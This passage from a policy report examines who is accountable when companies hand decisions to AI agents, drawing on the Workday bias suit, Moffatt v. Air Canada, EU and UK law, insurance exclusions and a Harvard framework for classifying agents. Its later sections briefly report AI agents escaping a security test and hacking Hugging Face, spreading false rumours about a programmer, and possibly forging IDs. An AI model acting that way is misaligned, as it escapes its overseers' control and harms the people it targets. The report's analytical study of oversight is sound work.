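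These examples aren't equally worrying. A lawyer who files an invented precedent could have looked it up and was free not to file it, so the penalty is ordinary accountability. A subcontractor who must process more than anyone could check, for a client that wants somebody to blame, is much closer to what Elish describes. Telling such cases apart requires knowing whether the person has the time to check the system's work and the power to reject it, not just their job title.

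*From Tool to Agent* (2026) found workers with little of that power. In some of the workplaces it studied, an AI system made the important decision, such as whether to grant a loan, and an employee, whom the study calls an "explainer-of-record", had to explain it to the customer. Some of these employees noticed that the system had missed something relevant but couldn't do much about it. According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), the researchers interviewed only 16 people, chosen for contrast, so the study is good evidence that such jobs exist but little evidence of how common they are.

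### The responsibility cascade

Companies increasingly chain AI agents together, which makes accountability more complicated than when one employee explains one decision. One model drafts a plan, another retrieves the data and a software tool carries out the transaction. SmarterArticles reports that a 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* calls the result a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes with each step.

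*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people who work with swarms of robots, lists the excuses available along such a chain. The designers can say that they only built an early framework, the data scientists that they picked the best metrics, the testers that they confirmed the system met its requirements, the managers that they relied on expert advice, and the operators that the system acted by itself. Each excuse may be true. In the shop, the employee who wrote the refund policy never saw the customer's case, and the engineer who connected the agent to the payment system never saw the policy.

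This is the problem of many hands again, now with software involved. According to AIhub, two things make it harder with AI: the systems act faster than people can intervene, and the law developed for decisions that humans make one after another. Speed seems more important, because a chain of five AI agents can finish before anyone has opened the file, whereas five people handling it in turn would each have a chance to stop it.

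The usual remedy is to name one person accountable for the whole chain. SmarterArticles objects that this may only move the blame to an employee "who signed off on a system they did not design". That objection is fair for junior staff, but it is weaker if the named person is the executive who decided to use the agents and can switch them off.

### Competition

Firms could also drop human decision-makers to save money, even if nobody wants to escape blame. In the worked example above, a human decision-maker cost the firm $24 more per decision than an AI system alone, while human review added only $1.50. If a rival leaves everything to the AI system and passes on the savings, the firm with human decision-makers must charge $24 more or earn $24 less per decision. Some customers might pay an extra $1.50 to know that a person had checked, but hardly anyone buying a kettle would pay an extra $24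 for that.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a much broader version of this argument. The paper argues that companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work. As AI systems replace that work, competition pushes each institution to rely on people less, and those that hold back fall behind. People could lose most of their influence this way even if no AI system seized power and nobody intended the result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to feel some of this pressure. He told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. A board could still dismiss an AI chief executive, but the AI wouldn't fear dismissal.

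Competition may leave human sign-off in place but stop people from reading what they approve. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) analyses software teams in which AI agents write code and a human must approve each change. It compares G, the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, with H, the number a person can properly check. If the shop's agent proposes 300 refusals a day and the supervisor needs eight minutes to understand each one, then in an eight-hour day G is 300 and H is 60. To get through all 300, the supervisor can spend only 96 seconds on each. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that once G exceeds H by some amount, checking stops working altogether and approval becomes a ritual. They define a "responsibility vacuum" as a decision for which nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it.

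They argue that more automated testing doesn't solve this. A reviewer with 96 seconds will check whether the tests passed instead of reading the code, because that is quicker. The change won't be visible in the company's records either, since the approval looks the same whether the reviewer read everything or nothing.

The argument rests on definitions and schematic examples, and Romanchuk and Bondar say it needs no measurements. But its conclusion depends on a condition they state themselves, that somebody must approve every decision individually. The shop could instead make one manager accountable for all 300 of the day's refusals. That manager would read 30 of them closely and stop the agent if too many were wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend something similar. The manager would know the agent's error rate quite well but nothing about most of the customers.

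Competition also doesn't remove every form of human control, because a firm that drops review that was saving it money will do worse than its rivals. Firms are most likely to drop review that mainly protects customers, as in the earlier example where customers bore half of the harm. Laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause would make them less likely to drop it.

### The November 2026 dispute

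In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about humanity delegating authority to superintelligent AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over that authority. Mills quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". The argument is based on results, so once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, for example, people should do much less of the driving. Amodei had also said that in many other cases people would want to keep control, even where an AI system would decide better.

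Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future". He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro's (2026) Newsweek article, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He opposes AI governing society but thinks it is often desirable for AI to complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also quoted his complaint that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Axios stood by its report.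 The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

The two sides disagree less about companies than the headlines suggest. Deciding on a refund or a loan is a task in Amodei's sense, while Wang and Altman objected to handing society over to AI. Altman can consistently want both an AI chief executive at OpenAI and human control of the future, provided that people still control OpenAI. Amodei is not a neutral judge of his competitors, but if his complaint about slogans is accurate, it fits the competition theory. That theory predicts that executives will disagree in public about human control while their companies sell much the same automation.

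### Whether responsibility gaps exist

Since Andreas Matthias started the debate in 2004, philosophers have argued about whether anyone is fairly to blame when an autonomous machine does harm. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) summarises the argument that a responsibility gap arises when an operator can't fully predict a machine's behaviour, because the operator then doesn't meet the conditions for responsibility and the machine can't bear it either.

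Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that there is any such gap. He argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, including asking for reasons, judging character and imposing consequences, which are flexible enough to apply to new technology. Other philosophers think the difficulty is that too many people are responsible. The shop's case partly supports the sceptics. Nobody could have predicted that the agent would misread this particular receipt, but the director knew it would misread some, and can fairly be blamed for leaving customers with no way to appeal.

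John Danaher argued in 2022 that it is sometimes good to have a responsibility gap, where nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs somebody, and the person who has to choose may suffer for it long afterwards. Handing the choice to a machine could spare people that burden, but only if others don't then insist on finding someone to blame. This is the best defence of delegating in order to avoid blame. It applies to a hospital that has to ration scarce beds but not to a director who simply doesn't want to deal with refunds, though the director can still misuse it by claiming that the choice is tragic.

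### What each theory predicts

| | Accountability as a barrier | Blame avoidance | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Someone with the time and power to refuse | A junior employee, a contractor or nobody | Whoever the law or customers require, as quickly as possible |
| Who takes the blame | The person who signed | "The system" or, after a scandal, the nearest employee | No firm prediction, since it depends on law and contracts |
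| What companies delegate first | Cheap, reversible decisions that nobody would have to answer for | Refusals, dismissals and cuts | Frequent decisions on which labour or delay costs most |

All three theories can explain why a shop would let an AI agent refuse small refunds, because these decisions are frequent and unpopular and involve little money. Other decisions distinguish the theories better. Managers who delegate to avoid blame would give the agent the refusals but keep the generous exceptions for themselves, since people enjoy taking credit. A shop that only wants to cut costs would automate both.

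The theories also make different predictions about organisations with no rivals. A government licensing office can't lose applicants to a cheaper competitor, so competition gives it little reason to delegate decisions to AI quickly. Blame avoidance might lead it to delegate quickly, because applicants who dislike a decision can complain but can't go elsewhere.

An even better test would be a law that made a named executive in each company personally liable for whatever its AI systems decided. If companies had been holding back because nobody would answer for the decisions, they should then delegate more. If managers had been using AI systems to avoid blame, they should delegate less. If competition had been driving delegation, little should change as long as the law bound every rival equally. A drop in delegation could still be ambiguous, because executives might cut back for fear of being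 sued. Those executives should take back the riskiest decisions first, while managers who could no longer avoid blame would have the least reason to keep delegating unpopular ones.

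## When the law demands a human decision-maker

British financial regulators can fine a named senior manager for failures in that manager's part of a bank, whether a person or a program caused them. But few laws dictate who or what must make a company's decisions. Some reserve a post or a signature for a human, and others require a human to take part in certain decisions. Most let a company decide however it likes and hold it responsible for the result. The rules that require a human cover fairly little of what companies decide, too little for the law to keep AI systems out of authority.

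### Posts and signatures reserved for humans

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies, and its code requires a board of one or more directors, "each of whom shall be a natural person", which means a human being and not a company. According to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on a corporate law blog, California and Nevada have the same requirement, and a Nevada director must also be at least 18.

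These statutes keep AI systems off boards, though legislators didn't write them for that purpose. The blog post discusses the more common question of whether one company can serve as a director of another. Delaware doesn't allow this even though a company can own property and pay damages, so the rule can't rest only on the need for directors whom a court can make pay. In a note for the Hastings Law Journal, Daeenabi finds that many of the reasons for the rule are historical and argues that companies should be allowed to appoint AI directors alongside humans.

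Fiduciary duties would be another obstacle to such a reform. Directors owe these duties to the company, which means they must put its interests before their own. In an article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that AI systems cannot take on such duties because they have no legal personality. Someone else would have to owe them on the AI director's behalf.

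The Delaware rule also reserves fewer decisions for humans than it seems to. The same section allows a company to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, because the directors of a large company can't make every decision themselves. They leave refunds, prices and most hiring to others, and that wording doesn't require the others to be human. Directors who defer to an AI system still take a risk. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or any other "person" with suitable expertise, and a court might decide that software isn't a person.

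The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They must certify that "the signing officer has reviewed the report", that to the officer's knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report risks a $5 million fine and 20 years in prison. These rules would allow an AI system to draft the entire report, as long as both officers review and sign it.

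Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime works similarly. It began in 2016, three years after a parliamentary commission complained that bank leaders had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". Regulators must approve each senior manager, and a written statement sets out each manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position "could reasonably be expected to take". Managers may delegate only to "an appropriate person" whose work they then oversee. Read literally, that might rule out software. But the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, treats AI as already covered by its existing rules, so the manager is as responsible for the software as for anything else in the department.

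Both laws ensure that there is a human to punish, without requiring that human to have made the decision. This is closer to GitLab's approach, in which a directly responsible individual can answer for work that an AI agent did, than to the IBM slide.

A few American state bills come closer to the slide. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which analyses bills for legislators, lists "officer, director, manager" among the posts the bill would close to AI systems. The bill went to the House technology committee on 1 October 2025 and had hearings that October and November, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. The committee had still not reported it out in April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House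 Bill 469* page. It will lapse if it hasn't passed by 31 December 2026, when the legislature's two-year term ends.

Two Missouri House bills, one from 2025 and one for the 2026 session, propose nearly the same thing. Both are titled the *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, and both add any "similar role" in a company to the list of forbidden posts.

Sentience is an odd basis for these bills, since companies aren't sentient either and the law has treated them as persons for centuries. The bills would also be easy to comply with, because they regulate formal authority and would leave most real authority unaffected. Unless a court read "similar role" very broadly, a shop could let an AI agent settle every refund as long as it never called the agent a manager.

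### Decisions in which a human must take part

European law regulates automation more by the type of decision than by job title. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan is significant enough to count, but refusing $80 for a kettle probably isn't. The article makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that another law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand "human intervention", put their side of the case and contest the result.

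In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a company to satisfy Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In the case, SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated credit scores, and the bank decided on loans. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this report's terms, the court looked at who had real authority and gave little weight to formal authority.

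Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most decisions with significant effects to go ahead without a human, as long as the people affected can contest them and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", which includes decisions that a person only signs off.

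The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to build each system so that it "can be effectively overseen by natural persons". Overseers must be able to override or disregard its output, and to stay aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

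These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used in hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until then, a European company that keeps a person in its hiring process does so for some reason other than the AI Act.

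It isn't clear how much these rules would help an overloaded reviewer. The supervisor who has 96 seconds for each of 300 refusals might have the training and authority that Article 26 requires. The Article also mentions "necessary support", which could include enough time, but it sets no minimum time.

These rules do block full delegation of some important decisions, but for a different reason from the slide's. The human reviewer has to be able to notice a mistake and reverse it. Nothing in Article 22 or Article 14 requires that anyone be able to dismiss, sue or punish the reviewer. A volunteer with nothing to lose could therefore fill the role. The reviewer does have to examine the case, and an executive who never opened the file would not meet that requirement even if they could go to prison for the decision.

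### Decisions a company can hand over and still answer for

For most other decisions, the law holds the company responsible for the result, largely regardless of how the decision was made. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't actually give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay. It argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. It found that Air Canada was "responsible for all the information on its website" and ordered it to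 pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt didn't need to be able to sue the chatbot, and would have had much the same claim against the same defendant if a call-centre employee had given the same wrong answer. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but lawmakers and judges elsewhere have moved in the same direction.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, is narrower. Jordan Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that it bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

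Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driver's seat. When an approved car is driving itself, that person becomes a "user-in-charge" and is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the car behaves and must have enough money to meet its obligations. This is the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone. The European think tank interface proposes extending the idea to AI agents, using five levels of autonomy, with responsibility shifting to developers as the user's control shrinks.

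The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. If defective software injures someone, damages their property or destroys their personal data, the manufacturer is liable even if it wasn't careless. The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer wrongly refused a refund or an applicant whose CV was wrongly rejected would not be able to claim compensation under it.

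Rejected applicants have had to rely on discrimination law, and the most important case so far concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down for all of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. Workday argued that it only sold software and so wasn't an employer under the discrimination statutes.

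In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss the main federal claims. The statutes at issue define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Lin held that a company can be an agent if it takes over the job of rejecting applicants. She wrote that Workday's role was "no less significant because it allegedly happens through artificial intelligence". Otherwise employers could avoid the law by handing hiring to outside software. But a spreadsheet seller wouldn't be liable if an employer used the program to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in choosing whom to hire.

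On this reasoning, a vendor's exposure grows with the authority its software has. An employer that lets Workday's tools reject applicants is still liable, and applicants may be able to hold Workday liable too. In June 2026 Lin applied similar reasoning to California's discrimination law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she held Workday could be directly liable under that law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were also liable.

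The 2024 order also describes an older ruling that complicates the barrier argument. In *Miller v. Maxwell's International* (1993), a federal appeals court held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under two of the main discrimination statutes. The court thought suing the employer was enough, because an employer that had to pay for a supervisor's discrimination "will quickly correct that employee's erroneous belief". So even when a human manager rejects an applicant out of prejudice, the applicant sues the company. The manager may lose their job, but the employer decides that. Replacing the manager with software therefore doesn't remove anyone the applicant could have sued under those statutes.

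Laws of this kind weaken the argument that accountability is a barrier to giving AI systems decision-making authority. They make someone answerable for the decision but let the company choose whether a person or an AI system makes it.

### When nobody can prove the harm

All this assumes that the person harmed can show what happened, and later events in the Workday case suggest how hard that can be. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) described this as a low bar. More than 15,000 people have joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, which Workday says could include millions of applicants. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

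In court filings reported in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday mostly argues that the plaintiffs lack proof. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each chooses which features to switch on. The plaintiffs reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features, but also from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data they had obtained didn't include it.

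Better data may exist, but the plaintiffs can't get it. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that they couldn't see the results of Workday's own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because the company's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's law firm advises other companies to put lawyers in charge of their bias testing.

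When mistakes are hard to prove, the people harmed are treated unfairly and the company has less incentive to prevent them. If only 20 of every 1,000 wrongly rejected applicants can prove the mistake, the company pays for about a fiftieth of the harm. Like the firm in the earlier example whose customers rarely complained, it has little reason to spend money on preventing mistakes.

Requiring a human decision-maker would not necessarily solve the problem. Workday relies on the human role in one of its main arguments, that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge Workday's role only one job at a time. If the software had clearly made every decision alone, the applicants would have a simpler case. Prejudice in a human recruiter is also hard to prove, and a recruiter doesn't reject people at hundreds of companies. Lin found Mobley's claim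 plausible partly because so many employers using the same software had rejected him.

Some gaps in the law do open only when software replaces a person, and one concerns intention. At a hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges and sells it to employers who don't know what it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for *intentional* discrimination only if it knew what was happening. If the vendor weren't liable either, nobody would be. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, see this as a general problem, because many laws make liability depend on intent and current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. They favour judging AI systems by objective standards of behaviour. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the problem is smaller than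 it looks. Courts can't see into anyone's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds.

The rule that makes employers answer for their employees leaves another gap. It applies only if the employee has committed a tort, meaning a civil wrong such as negligence. LawAI, a research institute, points out that a court extending the rule to AI agents would first have to call the agent's behaviour a tort, which means treating it as if it were a person's. If a clerk carelessly tells a customer's landlord that the customer is a fraudster, the shop may have to pay for the clerk's carelessness, even if it trained and supervised the clerk well. If an AI agent sends the same message, the customer might have to show that the shop itself was careless in setting the agent up. A careful shop could then escape liability for a mistake it would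 have had to pay for if a clerk had made it, leaving the customer worse off because a machine made the decision.

Long chains of agents make it harder to show who caused what. If someone asks a chatbot to draft an email, reads it and sends it, it's fairly clear who did what. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts this with agents that run on a schedule, remember earlier sessions and deal with other agents. It predicts that tort law will struggle to trace cause and effect in these cases, though it doesn't accept an agent's autonomy as an excuse. California's AB 316 wouldn't settle them, because a defendant can still dispute that its AI system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) questions the common view that existing tort law can't handle opaque and unpredictable systems, and notes that human decision-making is imperfect too. That seems right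 for simpler cases, since a court can ask whether a shop tested its agent and limited whom it could contact without knowing why the agent called a customer a fraudster.

Lawmakers can also make proof easier. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes strict liability as tort law's established way of dealing with complicated technology. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, which imposes strict liability, courts can also order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it because of technical complexity. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based cases, but withdrew it in 2025. People with financial losses or discrimination claims therefore get much less help than people physically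 injured by software.

The conclusion that company liability is enough holds up well when someone can see the decision and the damage, as Moffatt could. It is much weaker for small harms spread across many people who can't tell what the software did. In those cases the company is liable in theory but seldom pays, which gives it a reason to delegate more decisions to software. None of the gaps in liability gives a company a legal reason to keep a human in charge.

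### Legal personhood

Some legal scholars would rather give AI systems legal personality, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies already have it. If an AI agent had legal personality and some money, a court could at least order it to pay, so the slide's first line would become partly false.

*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company for this purpose, the "A-corp", which would contain an AI agent and have human owners. The owners' liability would normally be limited to the A-corp's own assets, to encourage people to use the form. A firm could therefore put its riskiest agent in an A-corp with only $10,000 in the bank. If the agent did $190,000 of damage to strangers, they could normally claim only the $10,000. The paper's answer is that limited liability "does not mean no liability", since courts can already hold a company's owners liable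 in some circumstances. The paper would accept unlimited liability if experience showed that owners were avoiding too much responsibility.

Others think personhood for AI is unnecessary. Gervais and Nay argue that agency and corporate law can already attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable humans and companies. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper also reject personhood and argue that liability must ultimately attach to natural or legal persons, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). Idaho ruled out AI personhood by statute in 2022, Utah did so in 2024, and the Ohio bill would do the same.

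Opponents of legal personhood for AI agents have the better argument when the deployer is an ordinary business. A shop that uses an AI refund agent already has assets and can be sued over what the agent does. Making the agent a legal person would add a second defendant with less money, and might give the shop a way to avoid paying. The case for personhood is stronger when there is no business behind the agent to sue.

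### The canine framework

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard propose sorting AI agents much as medieval English law sorted animals, by how dangerous they are and whether anyone is responsible for them. The examples below come from interviews with Weinstock in Harvard's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) and from Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026).

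| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Less dangerous | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| More dangerous | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

English law required owners to control dangerous dogs, tolerated foxes and had wolves killed. The Charter of the Forest of 1217, which the Harvard group takes as a model, regulated dogs near the royal hunting grounds. Owners had to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot to stop it chasing the king's deer, and paid three shillings if an inspector found a dog with its claws intact. The rule limited what the animal could do, much as a cap limits the refunds an AI agent can issue, and it penalized the owner for breaches.

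Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) describes the group's latest proposal. An agent with an owner would carry a "digital collar" that identifies the responsible person or company and describes what the agent can do. Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without one. An agent with no owner could become incorporated, and would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. The group thinks ownerless agents might choose to do this, since they could do little without network access. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach similarly proposes registering AI agents so that people can find out who is responsible for harm, trace its cause and know that there is money to pay for it.

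The framework doesn't always distinguish between whether someone is responsible for an agent and whether anyone can control it. Farrar's nearest real example of a wolf is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but everyone knew whose they were. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, illustrates the common-law rule for such cases with a farmer whose pet wolf gets out and kills a neighbour's chickens. The farmer has to pay, even if the wolf had always been tame. Applied to AI, that rule would make a developer liable for an escaped agent, however carefully the developer had guarded it.

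Ownerless agents are harder to deal with. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls them "feral" and compares them to feral animals, which have no owner to answer for the harm they do. The paper adds that a state can kill a feral pig but may be unable to delete an agent that runs on a system nobody can alter. It suggests attaching a named human to each agent so that someone still answers for it after its original owner dies. Weinstock also expects agents to become ownerless in more ordinary ways. One agent may hand work to others through thousands of layers until nobody can connect the harm to a person, or someone may set an agent running and forget about it.

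A shop could easily end up with a forgotten agent that nobody is in charge of, for example if an employee connected a refund agent to a supplier's system and then left. The shop would still be liable, provided that someone could work out whose agent it was. An ID linking the agent to its owner would help, as would a list of the company's agents and who is in charge of each. IDs may be least reliable for the agents that most need them, since an agent capable of breaking into Hugging Face might also be able to forge an ID.

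## Insurance and contracts for AI errors

A company that is liable for its AI system's mistakes can try to pass the cost on to an insurer or to the system's vendor. As of late 2026, the company deploying the system is still likely to bear most of the loss, because many American insurers have obtained permission to exclude generative AI from standard policies, vendors cap what they will pay, and specialist policies offer little cover compared with the worst possible losses. Most of these limits apply whether or not a human made the decision.

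### How a policy, an exclusion and an indemnity work

Under a liability policy, a company pays a premium and the insurer pays the damages the company owes to others, up to a limit. The company usually pays an initial amount itself, called the deductible. An exclusion is a clause that removes some kinds of loss from the policy. An indemnity is one party's promise in a contract to cover the other party's loss.

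Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI agent whether a kettle with a scorched base is safe to use. The agent says it is, the kettle starts a fire, and the shop owes the customer $400,000. If the shop's policy has a $1 million limit and a $10,000 deductible, the shop pays $10,000 and the insurer pays $390,000. If the policy excludes harm from generative AI, the shop pays the whole $400,000.

The shop could then seek the money from the agent's vendor. If the vendor had promised to indemnify the shop against such claims, it would have to pay the full $400,000. But if the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, and the shop pays $2,000 a month, the shop can recover at most $24,000 and must pay the other $376,000 itself.

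### The new exclusions

Until recently, most insurance policies didn't mention AI. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) argue that an ordinary liability policy should therefore cover injuries that AI causes, because AI is "just another cause of loss". Lawyers call this unplanned cover "silent AI" (Lyons 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers dislike it because they never priced it.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, drafts the standard forms that many American insurers use. In January 2026 it introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. These policies cover bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The broadest exclusion removes coverage for all three kinds of harm if they arise out of generative AI. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third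 applies to injury and damage from products and finished work.

The third form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as any system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". That clearly includes a refund agent built on a language model. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that the broadest form may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor. Rosanes writes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a builder who used AI for a single estimate might lose cover for a later claim about the job.

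The third form makes no exception for work that a person has checked. Under wording like this, the insurer could refuse to pay even if a supervisor had read and approved the answer about the kettle. So the exclusion gives the shop a reason to avoid generative AI altogether, but not to keep a human in charge of it.

General liability policies also have little to do with most management decisions. A wrongly refused refund injures nobody and damages no property, so these policies wouldn't normally cover it even without an AI exclusion. Other policies deal with hiring, professional advice and the conduct of directors, and the insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further than ISO in excluding AI from some of them. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes Berkley's "absolute" exclusion for professional liability policies and policies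 that protect directors and officers when they are sued. The exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, so the insurer might be able to refuse to pay just because a claimant alleges that AI was used.

More than 60 insurers, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Rosanes reports 4,078 filing records across 49 states and the District of Columbia, of which 2,369 were in force by 31 July. CSIS cites an approval rate of over 80%, while *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big “I”, gives just over 41%, with fewer than 1% refused. The lower figure comes from filings made between January and late April, so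 regulators may not have decided many of them yet.

These figures overstate how much cover companies have lost, because an insurer that files an exclusion doesn't have to use it. Big “I” calls such a form a "back-pocket tool". AIG has permission to use an exclusion but says it has no current plans to. A Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms didn't know in July how many insurers were adopting them. No leading court case had yet settled what the wording means. Insurers also aren't reacting to a large number of payouts. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

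### Policies that cover AI errors

Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. Several work through Lloyd's of London, a market where syndicates of investors back the policies. Armilla, a specialist whose backers include the Lloyd's syndicate Chaucer, covers losses from AI systems that perform badly or invent facts, up to $25 million per customer. Phil Dawson of Armilla, quoted by TPI Media Group, says that companies use advanced AI to "substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Armilla therefore insures the kind of delegation that the slide forbids.

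Testudo, also backed by Lloyd's, began selling policies in January 2026. The policies cover customers' financial losses from AI errors as well as injury, property damage and defamation, according to Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Testudo insures companies that use a vendor's AI system but not the vendors.

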